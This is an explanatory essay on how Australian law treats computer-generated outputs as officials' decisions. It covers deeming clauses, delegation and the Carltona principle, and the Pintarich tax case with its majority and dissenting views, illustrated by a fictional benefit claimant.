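# Treating computer outputs as officials' decisions, and what happens to human judgment

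## What it means for an official to decide

Automated decision-making in government is the use of computer systems to do some or all of the work of an official decision, such as whether to grant a pension or a visa. This fits awkwardly with statutes, which normally give the power to decide to a person, such as a minister, the head of a department or a tax commissioner. Many statutes now address this with a deeming clause, which treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official, who may never have seen the case. Australia's parliament added one to its social security law in 2001. By late 2024 the Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), had counted 46 pieces of federal legislation that authorise decisions by computer.

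Section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (Federal Register of Legislation) lets the department head, whose title is Secretary, arrange for the use of computer programs under the Secretary's control. A decision made by such a program "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". This is a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for a purpose although everyone knows it is not. How much this fiction can do is easiest to see in a single claim.

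### One claim, decided three ways

Joan Pike is fictional, but the payment she wants resembles a real one. The Department of Social Services' *Special benefit (SpB)* describes a payment for people in financial hardship for reasons beyond their control who qualify for no other pension or allowance. An official acting for the Secretary decides whether to grant it and how much to pay.

Suppose Pike, who is 58, loses her job as a machinist when a flood closes the workshop. She has $6,200 in the bank and owes all of it to the builder who repaired her roof. Under an internal guideline (also invented), anyone with more than $5,000 in savings should normally live on the savings first.

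A clerk opens the file, notices the builder's invoice, telephones him, and concludes that Pike has nothing to live on. The clerk grants the payment.

Suppose the clerk now has a computer program that reads the bank balance, compares it with $5,000 and recommends refusal. The clerk could open the file and disagree, but sixty more files are waiting, so the clerk clicks to accept. The Attorney-General's Department includes a similar case in its examples of automation, in which a human signs off a recommended decision after little or no analysis.

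In the final case, there is no clerk. The program refuses Pike a few seconds after she submits the form, and a letter goes out under the name of the Secretary, who has never heard of her.

Pike gets the same letter whether the clerk clicked or the computer acted alone, so she can't tell from it which happened. A lawyer could describe all three outcomes, including the clerk's careful grant, as the Secretary's decision, and most of the law that makes this possible is older than computers.

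### How a power gets from the statute to the clerk

When a parliament creates a power, it has to give it to someone. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022), a briefing from the government's own lawyers, starts from the rule that whoever receives the power should use it in person. A welfare system involves too many decisions for one person to make, so the law allows the holder to pass the work down. The method the holder uses matters a good deal.

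One method is delegation. Where the statute permits it, the Secretary signs a document giving the power to other officials (delegates), usually whoever holds a certain position. Delegates sign in their own names and use their own judgment. Unless the statute provides otherwise, the Secretary cannot direct them to a particular result, but can issue guidelines that they may take into account. Some powers depend on what the holder believes, as in "if the Secretary is satisfied that the person is in hardship". Under the Acts Interpretation Act 1901, a delegate may exercise such a power based on the delegate's own opinion, belief or state of mind. If the clerk in Pike's case is a delegate, the clerk, not the Secretary, must be satisfied.

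The other method, usually called the Carltona principle after a 1943 English case, leaves the power where it is and treats the subordinate's act as the holder's own. Wartime regulations allowed the Commissioners of Works to requisition property. The minister was the First Commissioner, but an assistant secretary in his ministry decided to take over a factory, as the UK Supreme Court recounts in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). The company, Carltona Ltd, argued that a commissioner had to decide in person. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, said that ministers have so many functions that "no minister could ever personally attend to them", and that an official's decision is, constitutionally, the minister's decision.

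When an official decides for a minister, the decision is in law the minister's own. The UK Supreme Court explained this in 2015 in *R v Secretary of State for Justice*, which lawyers usually call *Bourgass*. The official is not the minister's agent in the way an estate agent is a house owner's. Strictly speaking, the minister has not delegated the decision either, since a delegate acts in the delegate's own name.

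Australian courts adopted the principle and extended it to senior public servants. In *O'Reilly* (1983), the High Court allowed tax officers to issue demands for information under authority derived from the Commissioner of Taxation. The Australian Government Solicitor reports that the reason was practical, as requiring personal attention to millions of assessments would have reduced tax administration to chaos.

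Lord Greene gave two grounds for the principle, necessity and responsibility, and necessity extends more easily to computers. If a minister cannot read thousands of files, a department head certainly cannot read millions, and software may be the only way to get through them. Responsibility meant that the minister answers to Parliament for what officials do, and would also have to answer for giving important work to someone too junior to do it competently. This reasoning assumes that a competent person is doing the work. Lord Greene accepted that the minister need not "direct his mind to the matter" because an experienced official would be doing so. In Carltona the thinking passed from one person to another, so the court did not have to consider what happens when no person does it.

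Courts have also refused to apply the principle where they found that a statute required one particular person to make the decision. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. The law allowed such an order where it "appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered Adams's case. Adams twice tried to escape, and courts convicted him both times. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the order had never been valid and quashed the convictions.

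The legislation distinguished between making an order, which it gave to the Secretary of State, and signing one, which junior ministers could also do. Detention without trial was a momentous power, and it was possible for a Secretary of State to consider every detention order himself, as a later one did. The court doubted that there is any presumption in favour of Carltona, and looked instead at the legislation's structure and wording and the gravity of what is at stake. It said an earlier English judge was wrong to think gravity legally irrelevant.

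*Bourgass* found a different limit. Prison rules required the Secretary of State's authority to keep a prisoner in segregation beyond 72 hours, and prison staff had been giving that authority themselves. The judgment reasoned that a prison governor, unlike a civil servant in a minister's department, holds an independent office with its own powers. Attribution under Carltona therefore depends on a particular relationship between two people, and a court will check whether it exists. A deeming clause needs no such relationship, because Parliament has legislated for the attribution.

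### Discretion, and how a rule can swallow it

A computer can settle some parts of Pike's claim without controversy, such as her age and her bank balance. The official has discretion over other parts, such as whether her hardship is due to "reasons beyond her control" and what to do about money that she has but already owes. Discretion is a power to choose between lawful outcomes after weighing the circumstances of the case. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026), which advises Australian agencies on how to ask for legislation, separates decisions on objective criteria from decisions that take judgement. Its examples of judgement include whether a person is fit and proper, whether someone has made reasonable efforts, and whether a course of action is in the public interest.

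Officials with a discretion may have policies. The $5,000 guideline is lawful so long as the clerk remains free to depart from it, and it probably makes the treatment of claimants more consistent. It becomes unlawful when the clerk applies it as a fixed rule even though the statute requires each case to be considered on its merits. Lawyers call this fettering the discretion. A clerk who rejects a claim for exceeding $5,000 without looking at the invoice has fettered the discretion, and a program that can only reject claims over that amount does so every time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns agencies that the Senate's scrutiny committees look for fettering when a bill authorises automated decisions.

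An official's decision can also be missing when people are still part of the process. In April 2022, a change in Australian law required officers to consider a job seeker's individual circumstances before reducing or cancelling income support, but the computer system stayed the same. According to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, it went on cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a compliance failure, and 1,009 job seekers lost their benefits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", found that the cancellations were not lawful, as Austaxpolicy summarises it. An officer had recorded the compliance failure in each case, but nobody had made the decision that the new law required.

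### Two ways to challenge a refusal

If Pike thinks the refusal is wrong, she can ask for merits review, in which someone considers the case afresh and can substitute a better decision. Australian social security law provides several layers of it. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act as it stood in 2015, review began inside the department, then went to a tribunal and then to a second tribunal. Australia has since replaced both tribunals. A merits reviewer can read the builder's invoice, decide that Pike has nothing to live on, and grant the payment. Flaws in how the claim was first considered hardly matter at that stage, because the reviewer is now considering it properly.

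Judicial review is narrower. A court checks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one, so a case can depend entirely on how the decision was made. Pike could argue that the program fettered the Secretary's discretion. If she won, the court would normally set the refusal aside and send the claim back for someone to decide again. She might lose a second time, after that person had properly considered the facts.

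Both routes depend on Pike to start them. The Attorney-General's Department concedes that considerable harm can occur before complaints-based processes stop unlawful action. Both routes also generally require a "decision", which under the main federal judicial review statute means something final, or "operative and determinative". A step along the way, such as a program's recommendation to a clerk, does not usually qualify. So whether the computer's refusal counts as a decision has practical consequences for Pike.

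### Three questions in one word

"The Secretary decided to refuse the claim" sounds like a single statement. It bundles together answers to three questions that can come apart.

**Whose act is it in law?** The act is the clerk's if the clerk is a delegate, but the Secretary's if the clerk is working under a Carltona authorisation. If the computer acts alone, section 6A makes the act the Secretary's. Even this question can have more than one answer, because a legal fiction holds only for its own purpose. The Acts Interpretation Act deems a delegate's act to be the delegator's, but only for the purposes of the statute that allowed the delegation. The Australian Government Solicitor explains that this rule is meant to stop a disappointed claimant from asking the delegator to decide again. For judicial review, the decision is still the delegate's.

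**Did anyone think about the case?** This is a question of fact that can't be settled by looking at the name at the bottom of the letter or the clerk's login. The clerk who rang the builder thought about Pike's case. Perhaps nobody did when the clerk clicked to accept, and nobody did when the computer acted alone, although someone had presumably thought earlier about people with more than $5,000 in the bank. Carltona doesn't guarantee that anyone thought about the case either. If an authorised official signs without reading, the act is still the minister's, and showing that it was defective requires a separate legal challenge.

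Answering for a refusal can mean facing questions in Parliament, defending it in court, explaining it to Pike, or correcting it. If a clerk has handled the file and kept notes, one person could do all of this. If the refusal was automated, the Secretary can still be the respondent in a court case, but explaining the refusal is harder because the Secretary has no reasoning of their own to report and would have to ask whoever maintains the program.

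Legislation sometimes deals separately with whose act a decision is and whose state of mind counts. The Acts Interpretation Act has a provision on each for delegates. Section 6A has an equivalent of the first provision but, at least in its 2015 text, nothing like the second. In Britain, the section of the Social Security Act 1998 on the *Use of computers* instead allows a decision of the Secretary of State to be made "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". That makes an officer responsible for operating the computer, but not obviously for what it decides about Pike.

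The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, by contrast, deliberately links two of the questions, whose act a decision is and who answers for it. It tells agencies that a natural person must have ultimate responsibility for an automated decision, and that the typical way to arrange this is to provide that the decision is taken to be that person's.

The central dispute is whether that works. One could argue that once Parliament has attributed the refusal to the Secretary, nothing more is legally required, and that asking whether the Secretary thought about Pike misunderstands the legal fiction. But Australian judges have also treated thinking as part of a decision. According to Huggins's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a majority of the Full Federal Court held in *Pintarich* that a computer-generated tax letter recorded no decision, because no authorised officer had gone through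 the mental process of reaching one.

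## The view that there is no decision without a human conclusion

Joseph Pintarich was late with his Australian tax returns for 2010 to 2013. He blamed a long divorce, during which a trustee had controlled his property. On 10 November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement of account for $1,156,787.72. About $821,000 was tax and about $335,000 was the general interest charge, which builds up on unpaid tax. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) sets out what happened next. Neither side disputed the facts in the appeal, and the three judges split two to one.

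The Commissioner of Taxation can remit (cancel) some or all of this interest under section 8AAG of the *Taxation Administration Act 1953*, but only if satisfied that there are grounds to do so. One ground is that the taxpayer took reasonable steps to limit the effects of the delay, though if the taxpayer caused the delay, remission must also be fair and reasonable. The other grounds are that there are special circumstances or that remission is "otherwise appropriate".

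The Commissioner had delegated this power to a Deputy Commissioner, and Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. When Pintarich's accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, Celantano got the file. He asked the accountant for more information, and in early December he spoke to Pintarich by telephone.

The two men understood their agreement differently. According to Celantano's note of the call, Pintarich had to pay the full $821,762.75 in tax while the office was still considering whether to cancel the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing to take to his bank.

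Celantano entered some details into what he called a "template bulk issue letter", one of hundreds the office had. The system generated the letter and sent it out on 8 December over the printed name of the Deputy Commissioner. It read, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43", and the next sentence described that sum as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to 30 January 2015. Celantano had not read the letter before it went out, and he could not explain in court how the sentence about interest had got into it.

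ANZ Bank lent Pintarich the money on the basis of the letter, and he paid the exact sum on the due date. The sum was $17,352.68 more than the tax alone, so if the letter meant what it appeared to mean, the office had given up more than $300,000 in interest. In other letters and statements, the office told him something different.

| Date | What the tax office told Pintarich |
|---|---|
| 10 November 2014 | He owed $1,156,787.72 |
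| 8 December 2014 | It would accept $839,115.43 as a "payout figure" |
| 11 December 2014 | He owed $1,166,902.00 and interest was still accruing |
| 15 May 2015 | It refused full remission and gave him 14 days to pay $344,604.90 |
| 18 August 2015 | It had issued the December letter in error, and he owed $361,222.47 |
| 13 May 2016 | It would cancel a small part of the interest, partly because he had borrowed to pay the sum in the December letter |

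### Why the case turned on one letter

Pintarich asked the Federal Court to set aside the May 2016 decision. He argued that the office had already used its power in December 2014, when it cancelled nearly all the interest, and could not use it again to reach a worse result for him. Both sides accepted that if the office had decided to cancel the interest in 2014, the 2016 decision was beyond its power. The court therefore had to determine whether anyone had made a decision about the interest in December 2014.

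Justice Tracey, who first heard *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017) in the Federal Court of Australia, held that nobody had made a decision. He treated this as a question of fact. The letter might be evidence of a decision, he wrote, but it "is not, itself, that decision". To grant the request, an officer would have had to consider the application and its reasons, work out which part of section 8AAG applied, and be satisfied that he had the authority. Justice Tracey found that "[n]one of this occurred".

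Celantano thought he lacked the authority to cancel so much. An internal policy limited officers of his rank to cancelling $75,000, and he believed it bound him, although his legal authorisation had no limit. Justice Tracey took this mistaken belief as evidence that Celantano had not tried to cancel more than four times that amount.

Justice Tracey also thought it was a strained reading of the letter to say that it cancelled the old interest. He read $839,115.43 as just the tax plus whatever interest would accrue before the payment date. Although Pintarich lost the appeal, all three appeal judges disagreed with Justice Tracey about this. The letter's heading referred to Pintarich's account debt, which included the old interest, and "payout figure" suggested that the payment would clear that debt.

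### A conclusion and an overt act

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, held that a decision to remit interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of that conclusion, such as signing or sending a letter.

The test comes from *Semunigus*, a refugee case. In June 1998 a member of the Refugee Review Tribunal signed a decision and handed it to the registry staff. Later that day, before the staff had sent the decision to anyone, the applicant's adviser sent in further submissions. Justice Finn had to determine whether the member had already made the decision when the submissions arrived. He held that making a decision involves "reaching a conclusion on a matter as a result of a mental process" and then an overt act that makes the conclusion final, so that the decision-maker can no longer revisit it at will. Signing the decision and handing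 it over was enough, so the submissions came too late. On appeal, three judges accepted his statement of the law but differed over how it applied to the facts.

Nobody in *Semunigus* doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the case, and the dispute was over whether the overt act had happened. Pintarich had received a letter, so there was an overt act, but the thinking was missing. The majority acknowledged this difference but saw no reason why Justice Finn's general statement should not apply. That seems a little hasty, since he had introduced the statement with the words "for present purposes" and had no need to consider what follows when a letter goes out without anyone having reached a conclusion.

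The idea was not new. Justice Tracey had quoted a 1981 case, *Ricegrowers*, in which a judge described a decision as thought processes joined to an overt act. He also quoted *Guss* (2006), under which a decision requires some deliberation, assessment or analysis. Other judges had cited Justice Finn's statement with approval, including Justice Kerr, who dissented in *Pintarich*.

The test was straightforward to apply once the majority had accepted Justice Tracey's findings. Celantano was the only person considering the request. He had concluded that Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest. The majority regarded the interest as a separate matter that needed its own conclusion, so the letter contained a decision about the payment date but not about the interest, although it appeared to contain both.

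Pintarich's lawyers relied on a Western Australian case, *Polo Enterprises* (2015), in which two organisers applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The shire gave one of them a permit. The court held that in doing so it had also decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had considered a refusal. The majority in *Pintarich* thought those facts quite particular, because granting one permit necessarily ruled out the other. The case also concerned a different question, whether the disappointed organiser could use a statutory right of review. But the judge in *Polo Enterprises* had warned against reading Justice Finn's statement as a rule for every context, and the majority agreed that it "may not be applicable in relation to all issues".

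### Unfairness and uncertainty

The majority conceded that people might think it unfair for the office to go back on its letter after Pintarich had paid. But they said the court had to determine whether somebody had made a decision, and unfairness could not establish that.

The majority also considered the objection that people would no longer be able to rely on letters from government agencies. They thought that the circumstances were unusual and unlikely to recur often, and that an agency wanting to disown a letter would usually have to produce evidence that nobody had reached the conclusion it conveyed. They added that this letter did not expressly mention the application for remission and was open to more than one interpretation. That last point is the weakest, since they had just found that Pintarich's reading was the natural one.

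Pintarich could also have tried to hold the office to its word through contract or estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on. These claims fitted his complaint best, but the court never ruled on them. At the hearing the judges asked whether he wanted to argue them, and he did, but all three then refused to let him. They reasoned that if he had raised these arguments at the trial, the Deputy Commissioner might have called different evidence and questioned witnesses differently.

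Pintarich then sought special leave, the permission needed to appeal to Australia's highest court. The High Court of Australia's *Results of Applications Listed for Determination* (2018) records that the court dismissed his application with costs on 17 October. Campbell's *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (2018) reports that it did so because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success. The refusal was not a High Court ruling on the law, but it left the majority's judgment in place.

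### The case for requiring a conclusion

In April 2015, four months after the letter, Celantano wrote a memorandum about the same request. He set out the facts, made findings on each of the statutory criteria, and recommended refusing remission of the interest that had built up before the request. This is recognisably the kind of assessment section 8AAG requires, and nothing like it preceded the December letter. If that letter had cancelled the interest, the public would have lost more than $300,000 because of a sentence in a template whose author had presumably never heard of Pintarich. Parliament allowed remission only where someone was satisfied that there was a reason for it, and it's hard to see how anyone could be satisfied of that without considering the person's circumstances.

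The same reasoning could help a claimant such as Joan Pike, the fictional machinist whose benefit claim a program refused in seconds. She could argue that nobody has decided her claim yet and that the Secretary still has to. On this view, a department can't fulfil a duty to consider people's hardship by sending them letters.

A second argument for the view is that an agency should not be bound by a template error. Any office that sends standard letters in bulk will sometimes send the wrong one, and other taxpayers would bear the cost if every mistake were final. I agree that agencies need some way to undo such mistakes, but they may not need a rule that every decision requires a human conclusion.

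Justice Kerr pointed out that the Deputy Commissioner could have called the letter a purported decision, which looks like a decision but is legally defective. Since the High Court's ruling in *Bhardwaj* (2002), agencies can in some circumstances disregard a defective decision and decide again. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue this. To do so, he would have needed to identify a legal flaw in what the office had done, and an officer's account of his state of mind would not have been enough.

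In this case, a court could check Celantano's account against records he had made before there was any lawsuit, which lessens the worry that the majority's approach would let officials disown any letter they came to regret. He had written his note before the letter went out, and when the accountant asked in February 2015 where things stood, he replied the same day that he was still reviewing the request. Without such records, an officer's account would be harder both to believe and to contradict.

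### How far the ruling reaches

*Pintarich* comes up often in discussions of automated decisions, but the computer's part in it was small. An officer had charge of the file, and the system only wrote a letter for him. The tax office has stressed this. In a passage quoted in Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, it denied that the case involved "intelligent" automated systems or laid down any wider principle about them. That is a fair description of the facts, but the majority's reasoning is harder to limit to them. If a letter records no decision because the officer in charge had not made up his mind, a letter from a program with no officer in charge would seem even less likely to record one.

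A deeming clause might have made the program's letter count as a decision, but none applied to Pintarich's interest. The majority therefore did not have to say whether a provision like section 6A of the social security law, which treats a program's decision as the Secretary's, also removes the need for anyone to reach a conclusion.

The kind of power matters too. The majority were discussing remission under section 8AAG, which requires someone to be satisfied that there is a good reason for it. They noted that there was no sign Celantano had ever been satisfied of this, and that its absence might be a further basis for their result. If they had relied on that basis alone, *Pintarich* would be a case about powers that depend on an official's state of mind. They preferred the general statement from *Semunigus*, which is not limited to such powers. Both parties had also assumed that the office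 could not remit interest without making a decision, so nobody tested this.

The requirement is also less demanding than it sounds. Celantano had thought a good deal about Pintarich's case. He had questioned the accountant, listened to the history of the divorce and, it appears, received all the information he had asked for, but he hadn't reached a conclusion. The clerk who accepts the computer's recommendation to refuse Pike's claim because sixty more files are waiting has weighed nothing, but has arguably concluded that the claim should fail and expressed that conclusion by clicking. Under the majority's test, taken literally, the click would count as a decision but Celantano's letter would not.

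Justice Tracey's version, which required "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis", would exclude more of these clicks as decisions. The majority relied on his findings but stated their own test in terms of a conclusion. Whether a hasty conclusion is lawful is a separate question, which courts have mostly faced in cases about ministers who read too quickly.

### Whom the requirement protected

In *Pintarich*, the agency relied on the absence of human thought, to the citizen's detriment. The letter came from the right office, concerned the right debt, and arrived days after a conversation in which Pintarich had asked for something to show his bank. He had no way of knowing what Celantano had or hadn't concluded. Justice Kerr, who would have held the office to its letter, found nothing that should have put Pintarich on notice. The office's best reply is that it sent him three statements showing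 a growing balance before he paid, and he could have asked about them.

A citizen could in principle use the same rule against an agency. Sladen Legal warns the tax office that taxpayers could also start arguing that a letter which is clear on its face records no decision. But citizens would find this harder to prove, because the evidence of what an officer thought is in the agency's files and the officer's memory, and they would gain less by proving it. When the tax office showed that it had made no decision in 2014, it became free to make one that suited it better. If Pike shows that nobody decided her claim, she still has no money, and her undecided claim may be harder to get reviewed, because both kinds of review generally require a decision. She could ask a court to order the Secretary to decide, but she would then have to wait for the decision.

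So the requirement is most helpful to whoever wants to undo a favourable letter, usually the agency. It could still be a correct account of what a decision is, but this weakens the claim that insisting on human thought protects the people whose cases officials are supposed to think about.

### What the tax office did next

A week after the High Court refused leave, senior tax officials appeared before a Senate committee. Campbell reports that one of them, Deputy Commissioner Robert Ravanello, agreed that the affair was "a bad look". In 2019 the tax office published a decision impact statement, which sets out what a judgment means for its practice. Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* quotes the office's explanation that Celantano could not have customised the wording or the interest calculation, or even viewed the letter before it went out. He therefore did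 not read it because the system prevented him, not because he was careless.

Officers had used that template 82,217 times in the year to October 2018, or about 225 times a day. The figure doesn't show how many of the letters were wrong, and many recipients may have had no dispute about interest. But it gives some reason to doubt the majority's prediction that such cases would be rare, because the misleading sentence was part of a standard letter and could have misled anyone who received it while a request for remission was pending. Huggins also doubted the prediction, arguing that agencies were automating more of their work and that errors in code or data would follow.

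The office replaced the wording and promised to review all its payment-plan letters. It accepted that taxpayers should be able to rely on what it tells them. But it maintained that they should not judge from a document alone whether it records a decision, and that Pintarich's case required "a more fulsome survey of all of the facts and evidence". Sladen Legal objected that this leaves taxpayers to work out what the Commissioner has decided, when it is the Commissioner's job to tell them. The objection seems right, because the most important fact was what Celantano had concluded, and Pintarich could not have established that from his own papers.

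Some of the criticism had little to do with the definition of a decision. The Tax Institute (2018) published a blog post whose author found that question "intellectually engaging" but practically no help in running a modern tax system. Woellner (2020), in *‘It is a bad look’*, accepted that the office may have been technically correct, but thought it harsh not to cancel the interest when the office's own error had led Pintarich and the bank to act as they did. The majority's ruling did not require the office to collect the money and left it free to consider the request properly. The office points out that it did so three times and concluded each time that full remission was not warranted, so part of the unfairness came from decisions that people did make.

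The tax office was still revising these letters in 2026. In response to a review by the Tax Ombudsman, who oversees tax administration, it described a new $2,500 cap on the interest that staff can cancel over the telephone and a dedicated team for larger requests. It also acknowledged the review's finding that the legal basis for making a new decision "was not always well understood or clearly explained", which was much of the trouble in Pintarich's case. In the Tax Ombudsman's *Implementation plan GIC remission* (2026), the office agreed to improve its standard paragraphs and templates so that decision letters better acknowledge each taxpayer's personal circumstances. Such letters will look more like the product of someone's thinking, but under the majority's test, a taxpayer who receives one would still need to know whether anyone had reached the conclusion in it.

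## The view that an agency is bound by what it sends

Justice Kerr, who dissented in the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Pintarich*, agreed with his colleagues that Celantano, the tax officer handling the request, had never meant to cancel the old interest. He also read the letter as they did. He disagreed with them about whether the sender's state of mind can prevent a letter like that from being a decision.

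He thought that an agency has made a decision if, in the ordinary course of its work, it sends out what looks like one. The agency may have made the decision badly and may be able to undo it, but it can't deny having made it.

### A description of decisions, or a minimum

Justice Kerr thought the *Semunigus* test of a conclusion followed by an overt act fairly described what decisions usually involve, but he objected to using it as a checklist.

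In most judicial review cases, he reasoned, someone argues that an apparent decision is legally defective because, for example, the official misunderstood the law or didn't give them a fair hearing. Judges in those cases explain how a sound decision differs from a merely purported one. Pintarich's case depended on what the two have in common, which those judges had no reason to explain. Their rulings are a poor guide to it, just as a list of what makes a car roadworthy is a poor guide to whether something with faulty brakes is a car.

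Justice Kerr also pointed out that a decision can differ from what its maker intended. Courts have a "slip rule" that lets judges correct accidental errors in their decisions, and they would hardly need it if an order that misstated the judge's intention did not count as an order.

He then turned to automation, writing that the expectation that a human being will reach a conclusion before an agency announces an outcome may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already used computers to make decisions in bulk, and machines were making contracts with each other, so the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". Commentators often quote this part of the dissent, but his conclusion didn't depend on it. The computer in this case only produced a letter, and the rest of his reasoning would apply equally to a letter written on a typewriter.

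### What the world would understand

Under Justice Kerr's test, a court should look closely at whether the conduct fell "within the normal practices of the agency" and whether the outward act "would be understood by the world at large as being a decision".

Celantano's letter met both conditions. The office had given him the request, and he had authority to grant it. He discussed it with Pintarich and the accountant, entered the data and intended a letter to go out. The office accepted that the letter recorded a real decision about the payment date, and Justice Kerr found it artificial to accept that part and reject the rest. The majority had treated the interest as a separate matter, but Justice Kerr thought the two were connected because the extra time to pay had come out of a discussion about cancelling the interest.

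Justice Kerr supported the test with several comparisons. In one, Celantano dictates a correct letter, it comes back from typing with the wrong sentence in it, and he signs and sends it without checking. Justice Kerr saw no difference between that letter and the one actually sent. This is his most persuasive example because it removes the computer and leaves an ordinary office mistake, for which most people would expect the office to be responsible.

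He also compared the letter to a court order, which is a decision even if it does not express what the judge intended. The law has ways to recall, correct or appeal such an order, but they apply to a decision that already exists. This comparison is less exact than the one with the dictated letter, since people expect more formality from a court than from a letter based on one of hundreds of templates.

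Under this view, an official-looking message binds an agency only if the sender has some authority over the subject. If a dog catcher issues a tax demand, the recipient can safely ignore it, because it isn't even a purported decision. The recipient must also have had no warning that something was wrong. Justice Kerr found that Pintarich had no warning, but he did not discuss the growing balance on Pintarich's statements of account. That is a gap in the dissent, though a court could accept his test and still disagree with him about whether Pintarich had been warned.

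The bank, ANZ, had even less reason for suspicion, because it had taken no part in the telephone call. Justice Kerr observed that disregarding the letter might put the tax office's interests above those of a lender that would not have lent the money without it. Neither side had raised the bank's position, so he did not rely on it. But it helps explain why his test refers to the world at large, since people other than the recipient also act on official letters.

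### Two polo tournaments on one beach

Justice Kerr relied on *Polo Enterprises v Shire of Broome* (2015) as authority that a decision can be made without explicit thought. Two organisers wanted the same beach on the same day, and the shire gave the permit to Polo Enterprises' rival. Polo Enterprises could use a statutory right of review only if the shire had decided to refuse its application. Chief Justice Martin of Western Australia held that the shire had implicitly decided to refuse it by giving the rival the permit.

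The majority in *Pintarich* answered that the facts of *Polo Enterprises* were unusual and that the case concerned access to review. The first point is convincing. Someone at the shire had concluded that the rival should have the beach, and the refusal followed logically from that. Nothing Celantano had concluded required him to cancel the interest. He could give Pintarich more time without cancelling it, which is what he meant to do. *Polo Enterprises* shows that a conclusion can also decide whatever necessarily follows from it, but not that an agency can decide something when nobody has reached any relevant conclusion.

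The second part of the answer could help a person refused by a computer, though the majority did not spell this out. If "decision" can have a wider meaning when the question is whether someone may seek review, that person's position is more like the disappointed polo organiser's than Pintarich's. Joan Pike, the fictional claimant whose benefit a program refused, could accept everything the majority said about tax interest and still argue that the refusal counts as a decision for the purpose of review.

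### Undoing a letter without denying it

On Justice Kerr's approach, a lack of thought still matters, but only when a court asks whether a decision was lawful. The letter could have been a purported decision. Many such decisions, he noted, keep their practical effect until a court sets them aside at the request of someone with a sufficient interest, although under *Bhardwaj* an agency can sometimes disregard its own.

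Section 8AAG requires someone to be satisfied that there is a reason to cancel the interest, and the tax office could plausibly have argued that the decision was defective because nobody had been. Celantano's state of mind would then have mattered, but only because the statute made somebody's satisfaction a condition of the power. A court might well have agreed, in which case Pintarich would have lost anyway. So the view binds an agency to its letters less tightly than its critics might fear, though the agency can't escape a letter merely by showing that the officer meant something else.

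Justice Kerr held that the court could not decide in the Deputy Commissioner's favour on an argument the Deputy Commissioner had disowned. The Deputy Commissioner did argue that a decision to cancel the interest would have been irregular on its face. Justice Kerr was willing to assume that an obvious irregularity would have warned Pintarich and his advisers that the letter was not legally a decision. But section 8AAG permits remission wherever it is "otherwise appropriate", so a reader could not tell from the letter that anything was wrong.

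Pintarich's lawyers also relied on the presumption of regularity. As Huggins explained in 2018, when an official appears to exercise a power, the law presumes that the official has met all the conditions for exercising it. This helps someone whose only evidence is a letter. But other evidence can displace the presumption, and the office had evidence from Celantano.

Justice Kerr thought the late claims in contract and estoppel "not without potential merit", but he joined the others in refusing to hear them because the trial had not explored the facts they depended on. The contract claim would have treated the letter as an offer and the payment as an acceptance, and the parties' behaviour afterwards could have shown whether they had reached an agreement. For estoppel, Pintarich would probably have had to show that relying on the letter had left him worse off, which isn't obvious because he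 had used the bank's money to pay a debt he already owed.

### When the letter is a refusal

It is easy to sympathise with a rule that holds the agency to its letter when the letter brings good news, as Pintarich's did, but the rule also applies to bad news. A program that the department routinely uses produced Pike's refusal letter under the Secretary's name, and anyone who read it would think the department had refused her claim. Under Justice Kerr's test, the department did refuse it, even if nobody ever considered it.

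If the refusal is a decision, she can seek merits review or judicial review of it, which is probably more useful to her than being told that her claim is still pending. But the refusal takes effect immediately, and time limits for review generally run from a decision or from notice of it. If she is too ill or discouraged to challenge it in time, a refusal that no official considered may become permanent.

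Some agencies reduce this problem by automating only decisions in the claimant's favour. *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* (Ng et al., 2020) describes a "golden rule" reported by the departments of Home Affairs and Veterans' Affairs, under which a computer may grant an application but a human must be involved in an unfavourable decision. If an agency keeps to this rule, Justice Kerr's test would mostly bind it to decisions that favour the claimant. Ng et al. note that the rule is harder to apply in tax and social security, where the dispute is often about an amount. An $80 payment may please someone who expected nothing, but it is a partial refusal if they were entitled to $120.

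The test's reference to an agency's normal practices causes a further difficulty. If a department stops having people look at claims, unexamined refusals become its normal practice, so they pass this part of the test more easily than an occasional unexamined refusal would. Justice Kerr could reply that a court would still ask whether the refusals were lawful, which is a good reply only for claimants who get to court.

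### What scholars made of the dissent

Several academics who have compared the two judgments prefer Justice Kerr's. Huggins (2021), in *Addressing Disconnection*, favours it because it recognises that automation affects decisions in complex and varied ways. She also identifies a gap in the position of the majority, who expect an officer to have reached a conclusion even though nothing requires the officer to check what the computer sends out. Ng and O'Sullivan (2019), in *Deliberation and automation*, call for a "flexible, modern interpretation" of existing principles, or for new ones.

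Ng et al. are mainly concerned about access to the courts. They warn of a "perverse incentive" for agencies to automate. If an output is a decision only when a human has thought about it, an agency could avoid review under the main federal judicial review statute by removing humans from the process. They suggest that the High Court's separate constitutional power to review the conduct of Commonwealth officers might still allow some challenges. For example, a pensioner might be unable to challenge a computer's finding that she owes a debt, but could challenge an official who deducts money from her pension because of it.

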